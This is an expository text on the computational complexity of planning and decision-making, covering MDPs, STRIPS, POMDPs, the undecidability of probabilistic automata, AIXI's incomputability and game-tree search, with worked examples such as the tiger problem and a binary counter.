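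Yinyu Ye proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011) that policy iteration is strongly polynomial if the discount factor γ is fixed, as is the simplex method for linear programming when it uses Dantzig's original rule for choosing each step. But the bound on the number of steps grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Post and Ye showed in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) that for MDPs with *n* states, *m* actions and no random outcomes, the simplex method takes at most on the order of *n*³*m*² log² *n* steps, regardless of γ.

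Random outcomes were harder because they put more variables into each inequality. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero*, handle programs whose inequalities each involve at most two variables. This covers the deterministic case, in which each inequality links a state to just one successor, but not actions with even three possible outcomes, whose inequalities involve more than two variables.

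On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs, which Gil Kalai describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). Every discounted MDP can be written as a linear program with one variable per state, so an agent can now find an optimal policy in a number of operations that depends only on the numbers of states and actions, for any discount factor below 1. This settles an old theoretical question, but it doesn't make any MDP newly feasible in the formal sense, since Khachiyan's method already solved them all in polynomial time.

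OpenAI also showed that the simplex method cannot be polynomial on every linear program if it only moves along edges between corners of the region that the inequalities define, because some regions have corners that no short path connects. This doesn't conflict with Ye's theorem. In the form of the linear program that Ye's method uses, each corner is a policy, and moving along an edge changes the action in one state. With *n* states, *n* moves are enough to get from any policy to any other.

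These algorithms assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. A landlord might know only that a good house becomes shabby with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and want the policy with the best guaranteed value. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a linear program for a large class of such problems and strongly polynomial algorithms for a fixed discount factor. Allowing any discount factor is harder, because the problem then resembles a long game against an opponent who chooses the unknown probabilities.

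### From a list to a description

Few agents receive a list of their states. A robot in a building must track which doors are open, which lights are on and where each parcel is, and *n* such yes-or-no features produce 2ⁿ states. With 30 features, the linear program has more than a billion variables. In the lecture slides *Principles of AI Planning*, Malte Helmert (2009) notes that planning takes polynomial time in the size of the network of states, but that the planner's input is the much shorter description of the task.

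STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, is a standard way to write such descriptions. Each action has preconditions, the features that must be true or false beforehand, and effects, the features it makes true or false. A task also has an initial state and a goal. Actions are deterministic, and the agent can see the full state.

Even so, a short task can require an enormously long plan. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, describe a binary counter with *n* features and *n* actions. Imagine a row of switches, all off. Action *i* turns switch *i* on, but it works only if that switch is off and all the switches before it are on, and it turns those earlier switches off. The goal is to have every switch on. With three switches, the plan is:

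| Step | Action | Switches 3, 2, 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | off, off, on |
| 2 | 2 | off, on, off |
| 3 | 1 | off, on, on |
| 4 | 3 | on, off, off |
| 5 | 1 | on, off, on |
| 6 | 2 | on, on, off |
| 7 | 1 | on, on, on |

Only one action is possible at each point, so no shorter plan exists. With *n* switches, the plan has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. No solvable task with *n* features needs more, because a longer plan would visit some state twice, and the steps between the two visits could be removed. At a billion steps per second, the plan for 100 switches would take about 40 trillion years.

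The counter takes a long time to execute, but an agent can see at once which switch to flip next. The whole plan also has a short description: to turn on the first *i* switches, turn on the first *i* − 1, perform action *i*, and turn on the first *i* − 1 again. Bäckström and Jonsson proved that nested shortcuts like this cannot compress the plans of every task, and that other compact forms that let an agent read off the actions efficiently are unlikely to exist for all tasks.

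### The complexity of STRIPS

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that even deciding whether a task has any plan is PSPACE-complete.

Deciding whether a plan exists is in PSPACE because a planner can search without storing the whole plan. To check whether one state can reach another in at most *N* steps, the planner tries every state as a halfway point and checks each half the same way, with *N*/2 steps. It stores only one halfway point for each level of halving. For 100 features there are about 100 levels, so about 10,000 bits of memory are enough, although the search would take an impractically long time.

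Deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-hard because such a task can simulate any computer with limited memory. Bylander used features to record the symbol in each memory cell, the cell the machine is reading and its internal state. A few actions carry out each possible step of the machine at each cell, and the goal is for the machine to output "yes". A plan exists exactly when the machine does so. The number of features and actions grows only polynomially with the memory, so a fast planner could quickly solve every problem in PSPACE. This limit therefore depends on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE.

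Simon's satisficing agent gains nothing in these tasks, because finding any plan that works is already PSPACE-hard. Restricting the actions helps only if the restrictions are severe:

| Actions allowed | Does any plan exist? |
|---|---|
| At most two preconditions and one effect | PSPACE-complete |
| One precondition and one effect | NP-hard, exact complexity unknown |
| Any preconditions, but no effect makes a feature false | NP-complete |
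| One effect, and preconditions only require features to be true | Polynomial time |
| No preconditions | Polynomial time |

*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) examines the case whose complexity is unknown. If its shortest plans never grow exponentially long, the problem is NP-complete, because a planner could check a proposed plan in polynomial time. A computer search found that the shortest plan for a solvable task never exceeds 29 actions with five features or 39 with six, while binary counters with the same number of bits need 31 and 63 steps. These cases are too small to settle the question, but they suggest that plan length grows slowly.

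Finding the shortest plan can be hard even where finding some plan is easy. Bylander showed that it is NP-hard for both polynomial cases in the table. It is easy to rearrange stacks of blocks by putting every block on the table and building the new stacks from the bottom up, but Bylander cites proofs that minimizing the number of moves is NP-hard. A perfect optimizer has to minimize them if each move reduces its utility.

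### Chance and long horizons

Adding chance to a task described by features gives an MDP in succinct form. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) illustrates this with a sand castle. Two features, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, give four states. Digging a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. With time for only two actions, trying to build the castle twice succeeds with probability 7/16, while digging first and then building succeeds with probability 3/8, so it is better to skip the moat.

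When n binary features describe the state, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with at least a given probability is EXPTIME-complete, according to earlier work that Littman and colleagues cite. Exponential time is enough because the agent can write out all 2ⁿ states and solve the resulting MDP. The case where the agent must succeed with certainty shows most clearly why it can't do much better. The plan then needs a response to every possible outcome, just as a winning chess strategy needs a response to every move the opponent might make.

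Since P and EXPTIME differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem, even if P = NP. This limit applies even to an agent that knows every probability and always sees the state. The hardness of Bayesian inference and STRIPS planning, by contrast, depends on unproven conjectures.

Littman and colleagues raise an objection to the practical importance of this result. The only successful plans may be so large that nobody could write them down, in which case it hardly matters whether they exist. But an agent needs only its next action. Suppose it can either take a sure prize or attempt the task for a larger one. The right choice depends on whether the probability of success is high enough, so this one choice can be as hard as the original question. (Exact ties would blur the answer, but a more careful construction avoids them.)

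The proof depends on very long plans. If the agent can take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and its hardness is again a conjecture. If the agent must also commit to a fixed sequence of actions in advance, the problem is NP^PP-complete, as is finding the most probable joint assignment to some of the variables in a Bayesian network.

Discounting also weakens the effect of distant events. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 10,000 steps away is multiplied by less than 10⁻⁴³. Littman and colleagues note that converting a goal-reaching problem into a discounted-reward problem may require a discount factor exponentially close to 1.

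## Planning when part of the state is hidden

In a Markov decision process the agent sees the current state at every step, but few real agents do. A doctor sees symptoms rather than the disease, and a robot in an office building sees a corridor that looks like a dozen others. Hiding part of the state makes planning much harder, even if the agent has a complete list of the possible states. With a short fixed horizon, a problem that was solvable in polynomial time becomes PSPACE-complete, and with no limit on the number of steps, some questions about the best plan become undecidable.

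### Belief states

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards like any MDP. It also has a set of observations, and a probability O(*o* | *s*′, *a*) of observing *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′. The agent knows the probabilities and rewards but sees only the observations, not the states. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with the example of a robot that knows the map of a building but not its own position. If the robot chose each action from its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, so it needs some memory of what it has done and seen.

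A full record would grow with every step. The agent can replace it, without losing anything useful, by a belief state *b*, which gives the probability of each state in light of the whole history. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

*b*′(*s*′) = O(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*) / P(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum is the probability that the action leads to *s*′. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

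Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a row of four cells, with a goal in the third from the west. The robot recognizes the goal when it gets there, but the other cells look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and a robot that would hit a wall stays put. Suppose it is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot has probably been pushing against the east wall and should turn around.

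Updating a belief over *n* listed states takes about *n*² multiplications. If the states are combinations of features, the update is a case of exact Bayesian inference and can be as hard as counting solutions. Deciding how to act on the belief is harder than updating it.

### The tiger problem

The tiger problem is the standard small example. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward's door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Opening either door resets the problem, with the tiger behind a random door.

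The belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5. One sound from the left raises it to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

| Sounds so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the door on the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
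| Left, left, right | 0.85 | −6.5 |

If the agent has only one action left, it should open a door when it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, and otherwise listen. If it has two actions left, opening a door first is never better than listening, however sure the agent is. Opening a door resets the belief to 0.5, and the best last action is then to listen. If the agent listens first, it can open a door on the last step with more information.

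With a long horizon and discounting, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door. If sounds are only 65% reliable, the agent needs a lead of five, so it has to keep a longer count. Kaelbling and colleagues note that no known formula bounds the size of the best such policy in terms of the size of the problem.

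Listening reduces the immediate reward and is worthwhile only because it changes the agent's belief. Moving the robot along a corridor can also change the belief, so the framework doesn't treat listening as a special kind of action. A perfect optimizer therefore has to compare every action's immediate reward with the value of what the agent might learn from it, which depends on everything the agent could do later.

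### Counting plans

The agent always knows its own belief, so a POMDP is also an MDP in which the states are beliefs. This doesn't make the POMDP easy to solve. Even the tiger problem has infinitely many beliefs, one for each number between 0 and 1, so a linear program can't have a variable for every belief.

An alternative is to list the plans, since a finite horizon allows only finitely many. A plan is a tree that specifies a first action, then an action for each possible observation, then one for each pair of successive observations, and so on. With two possible observations at each step, a five-step tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 places for an action. With three actions to choose from at each place, there are 3³¹ trees.

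| Steps | Places for an action | Policy trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 |
| 5 | 31 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ |

The planner can ignore most trees. Each tree can be represented by a vector that lists its expected reward in each state. With one step left, the first entry is the reward if the tiger is on the left, and the second is the reward if it is on the right. Opening the right door has the vector (10, −100), opening the left door has (−100, 10), and listening has (−1, −1). A tree's value for a belief is the average of its entries, weighted by the belief, so each tree is a straight line on a graph of value against belief. The optimal value at each belief is given by the highest line there, and it is lowest in the middle, where the agent is least certain. The planner can drop any tree whose line is never the highest.

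Value iteration works on these vectors. A tree with *t* steps consists of a first action and, for each observation, a tree with *t* − 1 steps. If the previous round kept *N* vectors, the next round has |A| · *N*^|Ω| candidates, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| is the number of observations. In the tiger problem, only five of the 27 two-step trees are worth keeping, so the third round has 3 × 5² = 75 candidates instead of 2,187. In the discounted version, the structure of the best plan stops changing by a horizon of 56 steps. At 105 steps, Kaelbling and colleagues' program could no longer detect any difference between the vectors of successive rounds.

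The tiger problem is unusually easy, since other POMDPs keep producing new useful vectors in every round. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of observations, so three actions, ten observations and five surviving vectors give 3 × 5¹⁰, or about 29 million. Kaelbling and colleagues' witness algorithm avoids building all of them by searching for beliefs at which the current list of vectors gives too low a value. But even if the lists before and after a round are both short, no algorithm can always compute the second from the first in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which most experts think is false. (RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm solves in polynomial time without ever wrongly answering "yes".)

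### Why a short horizon is already PSPACE-hard

The number of trees shows only that listing them all is slow. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), which also proved ordinary MDPs P-complete, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the stronger result that planning over a finite horizon with partial observation is PSPACE-complete. This result applies when the input lists every state and the horizon is at most the number of states.

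A polynomial amount of memory is enough because the agent can explore the possible futures one at a time. It follows one sequence of actions and observations to the end, backs up a step, tries the next continuation, and keeps only the running totals along the current branch. The search takes exponential time.

The proof of hardness starts from quantified Boolean formulas. Such a formula puts "for some" or "for every" in front of each variable of a list of clauses. For example, it may state that for every *y* there is some *z* such that (*y* or *z*) and (not *y* or not *z*) are both true. This one is true, because *z* can be the opposite of *y*. Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem, much as 3-SAT is for NP. The reduction turns the formula into a POMDP that goes through the variables in order:

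| Formula | POMDP |
|---|---|
| "For some *x*" | The agent chooses the value of *x* |
| "For every *y*" | A fair coin sets the value of *y*, and the agent sees the result |
| The list of clauses | Chance picks one clause at the start, and the agent never learns which |
| All clauses are true | The agent earns 1 at the end if the chosen clause is true |

If the formula is true, the agent can choose values that make every clause true however the coins fall, so it is certain to earn 1. If the formula is false, then under any policy some sequence of coin tosses leaves at least one clause false. That clause may be the one picked at random, so the expected reward is less than 1. Determining whether the best expected reward equals 1 therefore also determines whether the formula is true.

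In the example, the agent sees *y* and then sets *z* to the opposite value, so it always wins. If the formula began "for some *z*, for every *y*" instead, the agent would have to choose *z* before seeing the coin. One of the two clauses would then always be true and the other would be true half the time, so the agent would win with probability 3/4.

The clause must be hidden from the agent. Take the false formula "for some *x*, both *x* and not *x*", whose clauses are *x* and not *x*. An agent that knew which clause had been picked at random could set *x* to satisfy it and always win, but without that knowledge it wins half the time. Hiding the clause forces the agent to find values that satisfy all the clauses at once. If the agent could see the clause, it would know everything relevant about the state and could solve the problem in polynomial time as an ordinary MDP.

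The POMDP stays small because its state records only the chosen clause, the current variable and its value, and whether any value so far has made the clause true. There are a few states for each combination of a clause and a variable, so 100 variables and 400 clauses give a few hundred thousand states at most. The agent has to remember the earlier values itself, and a complete policy may need a different response to every sequence of coin tosses.

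The agent lacks only one fact, the number of a clause, which is chosen at random at the start and which the agent's actions cannot change. Planning can therefore be hard even when the hidden facts are simple and unaffected by what the agent does. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a related proof that planning is PSPACE-complete even if actions never change the hidden state and only gather information about it.

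Like the hardness of STRIPS planning, this limit depends on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE. The reduction also leaves room for nearly optimal plans, because the difference between a true and a false formula can be tiny. With 50 clauses and 20 coins, a policy for a false formula might fail with a probability of only one in 50 × 2²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. (For several other kinds of POMDP, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that even near-optimal policies are unlikely to be within reach of polynomial-time algorithms.)

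### An agent that observes nothing

Removing the remaining observations makes the problem easier, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that it becomes NP-complete. An agent that observes nothing has no observations to base its actions on, so its plan is a sequence of actions. With three actions and five steps there are 3⁵ = 243 sequences, compared with 6 × 10¹⁴ trees. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the horizon, but each sequence is short, and its value can be checked in polynomial time by updating the belief after each action.

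The same construction shows that the problem is NP-hard, because 3-SAT is a special case of it. If the formula has no "for every", the agent sets all the variables itself, with no coins to watch, and it can earn 1 for certain only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

Blind planning was NP^PP-complete in the earlier case, where states were described by features. It is easier when the states are listed, because the sums are short and only the search for a plan remains hard.

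An agent with useful observations can always ignore them, so it never does worse than a blind agent if both plan perfectly. The blind agent's planning problem is easier because it has fewer plans to compare, but its best plan may be poor.

### Probabilistic automata and dominoes

If the agent can act for as long as it likes, even blind planning becomes undecidable. The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has a finite number of states and reads a word one symbol at a time. After each symbol it moves to a random state, with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the current state. It accepts the word if it ends in one of its accepting states. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts any word with probability above a threshold such as 1/2.

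Even with a finite number of states, no search is guaranteed to settle the question, however long it runs, because a probability can store an unlimited amount of information. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, traces three proofs, the earliest by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969. Two start from the Post correspondence problem, which one can picture as a puzzle with dominoes.

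Each domino has one word on its top half and another on its bottom half, and there are unlimited copies of each kind. The puzzle is to lay some of them in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same thing. For example, if one kind has *a* above *ab* and the other has *bb* above *b*, laying the first and then the second gives *abb* on both lines. The problem is undecidable even with only five kinds of domino, meaning that no algorithm can tell for every such set whether a matching row exists.

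The first step in turning the puzzle into an automaton is to write *a* as the digit 1 and *b* as the digit 2, so that a line of letters becomes a decimal fraction. The row above becomes 0.122 on both lines. An automaton with three states, "yes", "no" and "undecided", can hold such a fraction as a probability. It starts undecided. If it reads a domino with *bb* on top while undecided, for instance, it moves to "yes" with probability 0.22, stays undecided with probability 0.01, and otherwise moves to "no". Once it reaches "yes" or "no", it stays there.

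After the first domino in the example, the automaton for the top line is in "yes" with probability 0.1 and undecided with probability 0.1. The second domino adds 0.1 × 0.22 to the probability of "yes", bringing it to 0.122. In general, the probability of "yes" is exactly the fraction whose digits after the point are the top line. A second automaton does the same for the bottom line.

Call the two fractions *x* and *y*. A larger automaton can compare them by choosing one of three tests at random before it starts to read:

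- With probability 1/2, it runs one copy for each line and accepts if both end in "yes", which has probability *xy*.
- With probability 1/4, it runs two independent copies for the top line and accepts unless both end in "yes", which has probability 1 − *x*².
- With probability 1/4, it does the same for the bottom line, which gives 1 − *y*².

The total probability of acceptance is

½*xy* + ¼(1 − *x*²) + ¼(1 − *y*²) = ½ − ¼(*x* − *y*)²

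This equals 1/2 if the two lines match and is lower otherwise. After the first domino alone it is 0.4999, and after both it is 0.5. Deciding whether any row of dominoes reaches 1/2 would therefore solve the puzzle. (The automaton has to reject the empty row, which would match trivially.) To get a probability strictly above the threshold, Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* adds a bonus that shrinks as the row gets longer and is always too small to make up for a mismatch.

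That paper also constructs a single automaton with only seven states for which the problem is undecidable, even though all the transition probabilities are fixed and only the starting distribution varies. Rote's earlier paper shows that, if the number of states can vary, the problem remains undecidable with two symbols and every transition probability equal to 0, 1/2 or 1.

### From automata to plans

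A probabilistic automaton can be read as a planning problem in which the symbols are actions and the accepting states are goals. A word is then a plan, and its acceptance probability is the plan's chance of success. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2013) describes a probabilistic automaton as a POMDP with only one observation, which tells the agent nothing. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) uses this connection to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether any plan has a probability of success above a given threshold. The proof doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture, and more computing power doesn't help.

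In the seven-state case, the agent knows exactly how its world works and is unsure only which state it starts in. Even so, there is no general method for determining from its initial probabilities whether some sequence of actions is good enough.

If a good enough plan exists, the agent can find it by going through all plans in order of length and computing the exact success probability of each. If there is no such plan, the search goes on forever, and no general rule exists for when to give up.

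The third proof in Rote's survey, by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton in 1989, shows that the problem is undecidable even without close calls like the choice between 0.4999 and 0.5. It uses a simple computer with two counters, each of which can hold any whole number. No algorithm can tell for every program whether such a machine will halt. The automaton reads what is supposed to be a record of the machine's run and has to check that each counter value follows from the one before.

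A finite automaton can't remember a large number, but it can compare two of them by tossing coins. Suppose the record shows two numbers as rows of *i* and *j* marks. By tossing a few coins for each mark, the automaton can arrange for one event to have probability 2⁻²ⁱ + 2⁻²ʲ and a second to have probability 2 · 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾. The first probability exceeds the second by (2⁻ⁱ − 2⁻ʲ)², so they are equal if *i* = *j* and the first is larger otherwise. Both events are very rare when the numbers are large, so the word must repeat the whole record an enormous number of times. With some refinements, the automaton can tell good records from bad ones almost without error by comparing how often such events occur. Lipton later wrote in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (2009) that randomness can turn a weak model of computation into one that can compute anything.

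The result, for any small ε, is a family of automata that each either accept some word with probability above 1 − ε or accept every word with probability below ε. No algorithm can always tell which. Suppose an agent can take a sure 50 cents or feed one of these automata a word of any length and win $1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. With ε = 0.01, the second option is worth either more than 99 cents or less than one cent. No algorithm can always choose correctly, and a wrong choice costs at least 49 cents.

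If a plan must succeed with probability exactly 1, only the set of states the agent could be in matters, and *n* states have at most 2ⁿ such sets. Deciding whether a blind agent has such a plan is PSPACE-complete. Chatterjee and Chmelík studied agents that receive observations and must, with probability 1, earn a long-run average reward of 1 per step, the maximum possible. Deciding whether an agent with finite memory can do this is EXPTIME-complete, so the problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, even though the input lists every state. Some agents need exponentially large memories to succeed. If the agent can have infinite memory, the problem becomes undecidable again.

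### Cutting off the horizon

Undecidability of this kind depends on rewards that count just as much however late they come. An agent that discounts the future can ignore everything after some point. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, all the rewards after the first *k* steps are worth at most

γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + … = γᵏ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95, this falls below 0.1 at *k* = 104. An agent that finds the best plan for the first 104 steps and then acts arbitrarily gets within 0.1 of the best possible total, which can be as high as 20. A finite horizon has finitely many plans, so an algorithm can find the best one. The same argument works for any discount factor below 1 and any margin of error, though the necessary horizon grows as the discount factor approaches 1 or the margin shrinks. With γ = 0.99, getting within 0.1 takes 688 steps.

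What stays undecidable under discounting is the exact threshold question, as Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved. A small change to the automaton game shows why. Let the agent stop whenever it likes, gaining 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and losing 1 if it isn't. If it stops after *t* steps and the acceptance probability is *p*, the expected discounted reward is

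γᵗ · (*p* − (1 − *p*)) = γᵗ(2*p* − 1)

This is positive exactly when *p* is above 1/2. So some plan is worth more than zero exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, and no algorithm can decide this in every case.

This is consistent with the argument about the horizon. The agent can compute the best plan's value to within 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001. If the true value differs from the threshold, these estimates eventually show which is larger. If the two are exactly equal, the agent never knows whether a longer calculation would reveal a difference. But when the agent is choosing between the game and a sure reward equal to the threshold, either option is optimal if they tie exactly. If the agent stops calculating at an error of 0.001, it loses at most 0.001 in value by choosing wrongly.

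Undecidability alone therefore barely limits an agent that discounts future rewards. The 1999 abstract extended the results to approximation in general terms, but the 2003 version does so only for objectives without discounting. For those objectives, the gap in Condon and Lipton's automata means that even a rough estimate can be impossible to compute. A fixed deadline also removes the undecidability, with or without discounting, because it leaves finitely many plans.

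A planning problem can be computable in principle but infeasible to solve in practice. An agent with three actions and two possible observations at each step has 6¹⁰⁴, or about 10⁸¹, possible histories over 104 steps, roughly ten times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pruning makes the tiger problem easy at this horizon, but the PSPACE-hardness result makes it unlikely that pruning will always work this well.

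### When the environment is unknown

All these results assume that the agent knows the probabilities that govern its world. An agent that doesn't know them can treat them as part of the hidden state. For example, a landlord might think that the yearly probability of a good house becoming shabby is either 0.4 or 0.6. The landlord then faces a POMDP in which the correct figure is hidden and each year's outcome is an observation. When there are only a few possible worlds, planning while learning which one is real is therefore still POMDP planning.

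AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that some program can produce, including those whose programs get stuck and stop giving output. It gives more prior weight to environments with shorter programs, updates the weights with experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all the environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

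Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that AIXI is incomputable. Suppose that a program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then use this program to predict what the agent will do. The agent would get no reward as long as it did what the program predicted, but once it did anything else, it would get a reward of 1 at every later step. AIXI would always do what the program predicted, so it would never get a reward.

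But AIXI learns from experience. As the zeros accumulate, the reward it expects from carrying on as before shrinks toward zero. The environment just described has some positive prior weight *w* and is always consistent with what AIXI sees. In that environment a different action would earn the maximum reward forever, so the expected value of deviating is always at least *w* on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI's expected reward for carrying on eventually falls below *w*, so it must deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program predicts it correctly. The argument resembles the proof that P and EXPTIME differ, where a program also fails on a question about its own behavior.

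The weight AIXI gives each environment depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and for some languages even near-optimal action is incomputable. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that presents the agent with a number *n* and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the *n*-th program halts; otherwise the environment stops and gives no reward. A computer can simulate this environment by running the *n*-th program and withholding the rewards until it halts. If this environment has enough weight under the chosen language, the two actions differ in value by at least 1/8. An agent that always came within 1/9 of the optimum would have to choose correctly every time, and would therefore solve the halting problem.

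Near-optimal versions of AIXI can still be limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but there is no way to know in general how close the current guess is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision". In a discounted POMDP, by contrast, the agent can fix its margin of error in advance and knows when it has calculated enough.

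Even this result required a change to AIXI's definition. With an infinite horizon, the original version counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, so the revised agent chooses the first, and a near-optimal version of it is limit-computable. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies other ways of valuing futures that may end, but it doesn't directly improve on the limit-computability result.

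AIXI is incomputable because it weighs every possible program. Leike and Hutter show that if an agent knows its environment, and the environment's probabilities and the discount factors are computable, then planning over a truncated horizon gives a near-optimal policy in finite time. This result covers environments far more complicated than any finite-state POMDP, but it gives no bound on the computation time.

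## Games and teams of agents

In the planning problems so far, everything outside the agent's control follows fixed probabilities. Other agents have their own aims, and their actions depend on what they expect the first agent to do. The simplest case is a game in which two players with opposed interests take turns and both see the whole position.

### Minimax and the game tree

Suppose White makes one move, Black makes one reply, and the game ends with Black paying White some number of dollars.

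| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 7 | **4** |
| B | 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

Black will pick the smallest number in the row, so White should choose A, the row whose smallest number is largest. In a longer game, the players use the same reasoning, called minimax, to work backward from the end, taking the maximum at White's turns and the minimum at Black's.

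Minimax assumes that Black plays perfectly. If Black replied at random, C would be White's best move, with an average of $6.33 against $5.67 for A or B. An agent with a fixed model of how its opponent picks a move in each position can treat the opponent as another source of chance, which turns the game into a Markov decision process. A perfect optimizer needs minimax when it models its opponent as a perfect optimizer too.

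If each position allows *b* moves and the game lasts *d* moves between the two players, there are *b*ᵈ possible games. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that a move by White and a reply by Black in chess allow about 1,000 combinations. A typical game has 40 such pairs, which gives about 10¹²⁰ possible games.

With a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning, minimax doesn't have to look at every ending. In the example, once White knows that A is worth $4, the first reply to B shows that B is worth at most $3, so White can skip the other two. The second reply to C rules out C in the same way. White looks at six of the nine endings, and would have needed only five by starting with Black's best reply to C.

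With the best moves always first and an even number of moves, alpha-beta looks at 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 endings. To prove that a game is worth $4, one has to show that White can get at least $4 and that Black can hold White to $4. The first half needs only one move at each of White's turns, but every reply by Black, which makes *b*^(*d*/2) endings. The second half needs equally many, and the two halves share one ending. For *b* = 35, a common figure for chess, the numbers are:

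| Moves ahead | All endings | Alpha-beta with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |
| 80 | 3 × 10¹²³ | 10⁶² |

Alpha-beta therefore lets a program search up to twice as far ahead in the same time. Perfect move ordering would require already knowing the best moves, so programs estimate the order, often from a shallower search. Even with perfect ordering, search time grows exponentially with depth.

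### Large trees and hard games

An exponentially large game tree rules out only methods that search the tree. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With ten piles of a million counters each, the tree is far larger than that of chess. But the player to move can win if, when the pile sizes are written in binary one above another, at least one column has an odd number of ones. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single one. Reducing the 3 to 1 makes every column even, and the player can make them even again after each of the opponent's moves until the counters run out.

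Showing that no such shortcut exists for chess requires a proof about every algorithm, and such a proof requires letting the size of the board grow. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an *n* × *n* board is EXPTIME-complete.

Exponential time is enough because a computer can list all the positions. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(*n*²) arrangements. The computer marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position marked lost, and as lost if every move leads to a position marked won. Positions that it never marks are draws.

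It can't do much better because a game with short positions can reproduce an exponentially long computation. Suppose a computer runs for 2ⁿ steps, and one player, Prover, claims that a certain memory cell holds a certain symbol at the end. That symbol depends only on a few neighboring cells one step earlier. Prover states what those cells held, and the other player, Doubter, picks one of these statements to dispute. They continue back to the first step, where they can check the disputed statement against the input. If Prover's first claim is false, at least one of the statements Prover gives to support it is also false, and Doubter can keep picking false ones until the end. Prover can therefore force a win exactly when the first claim is true.

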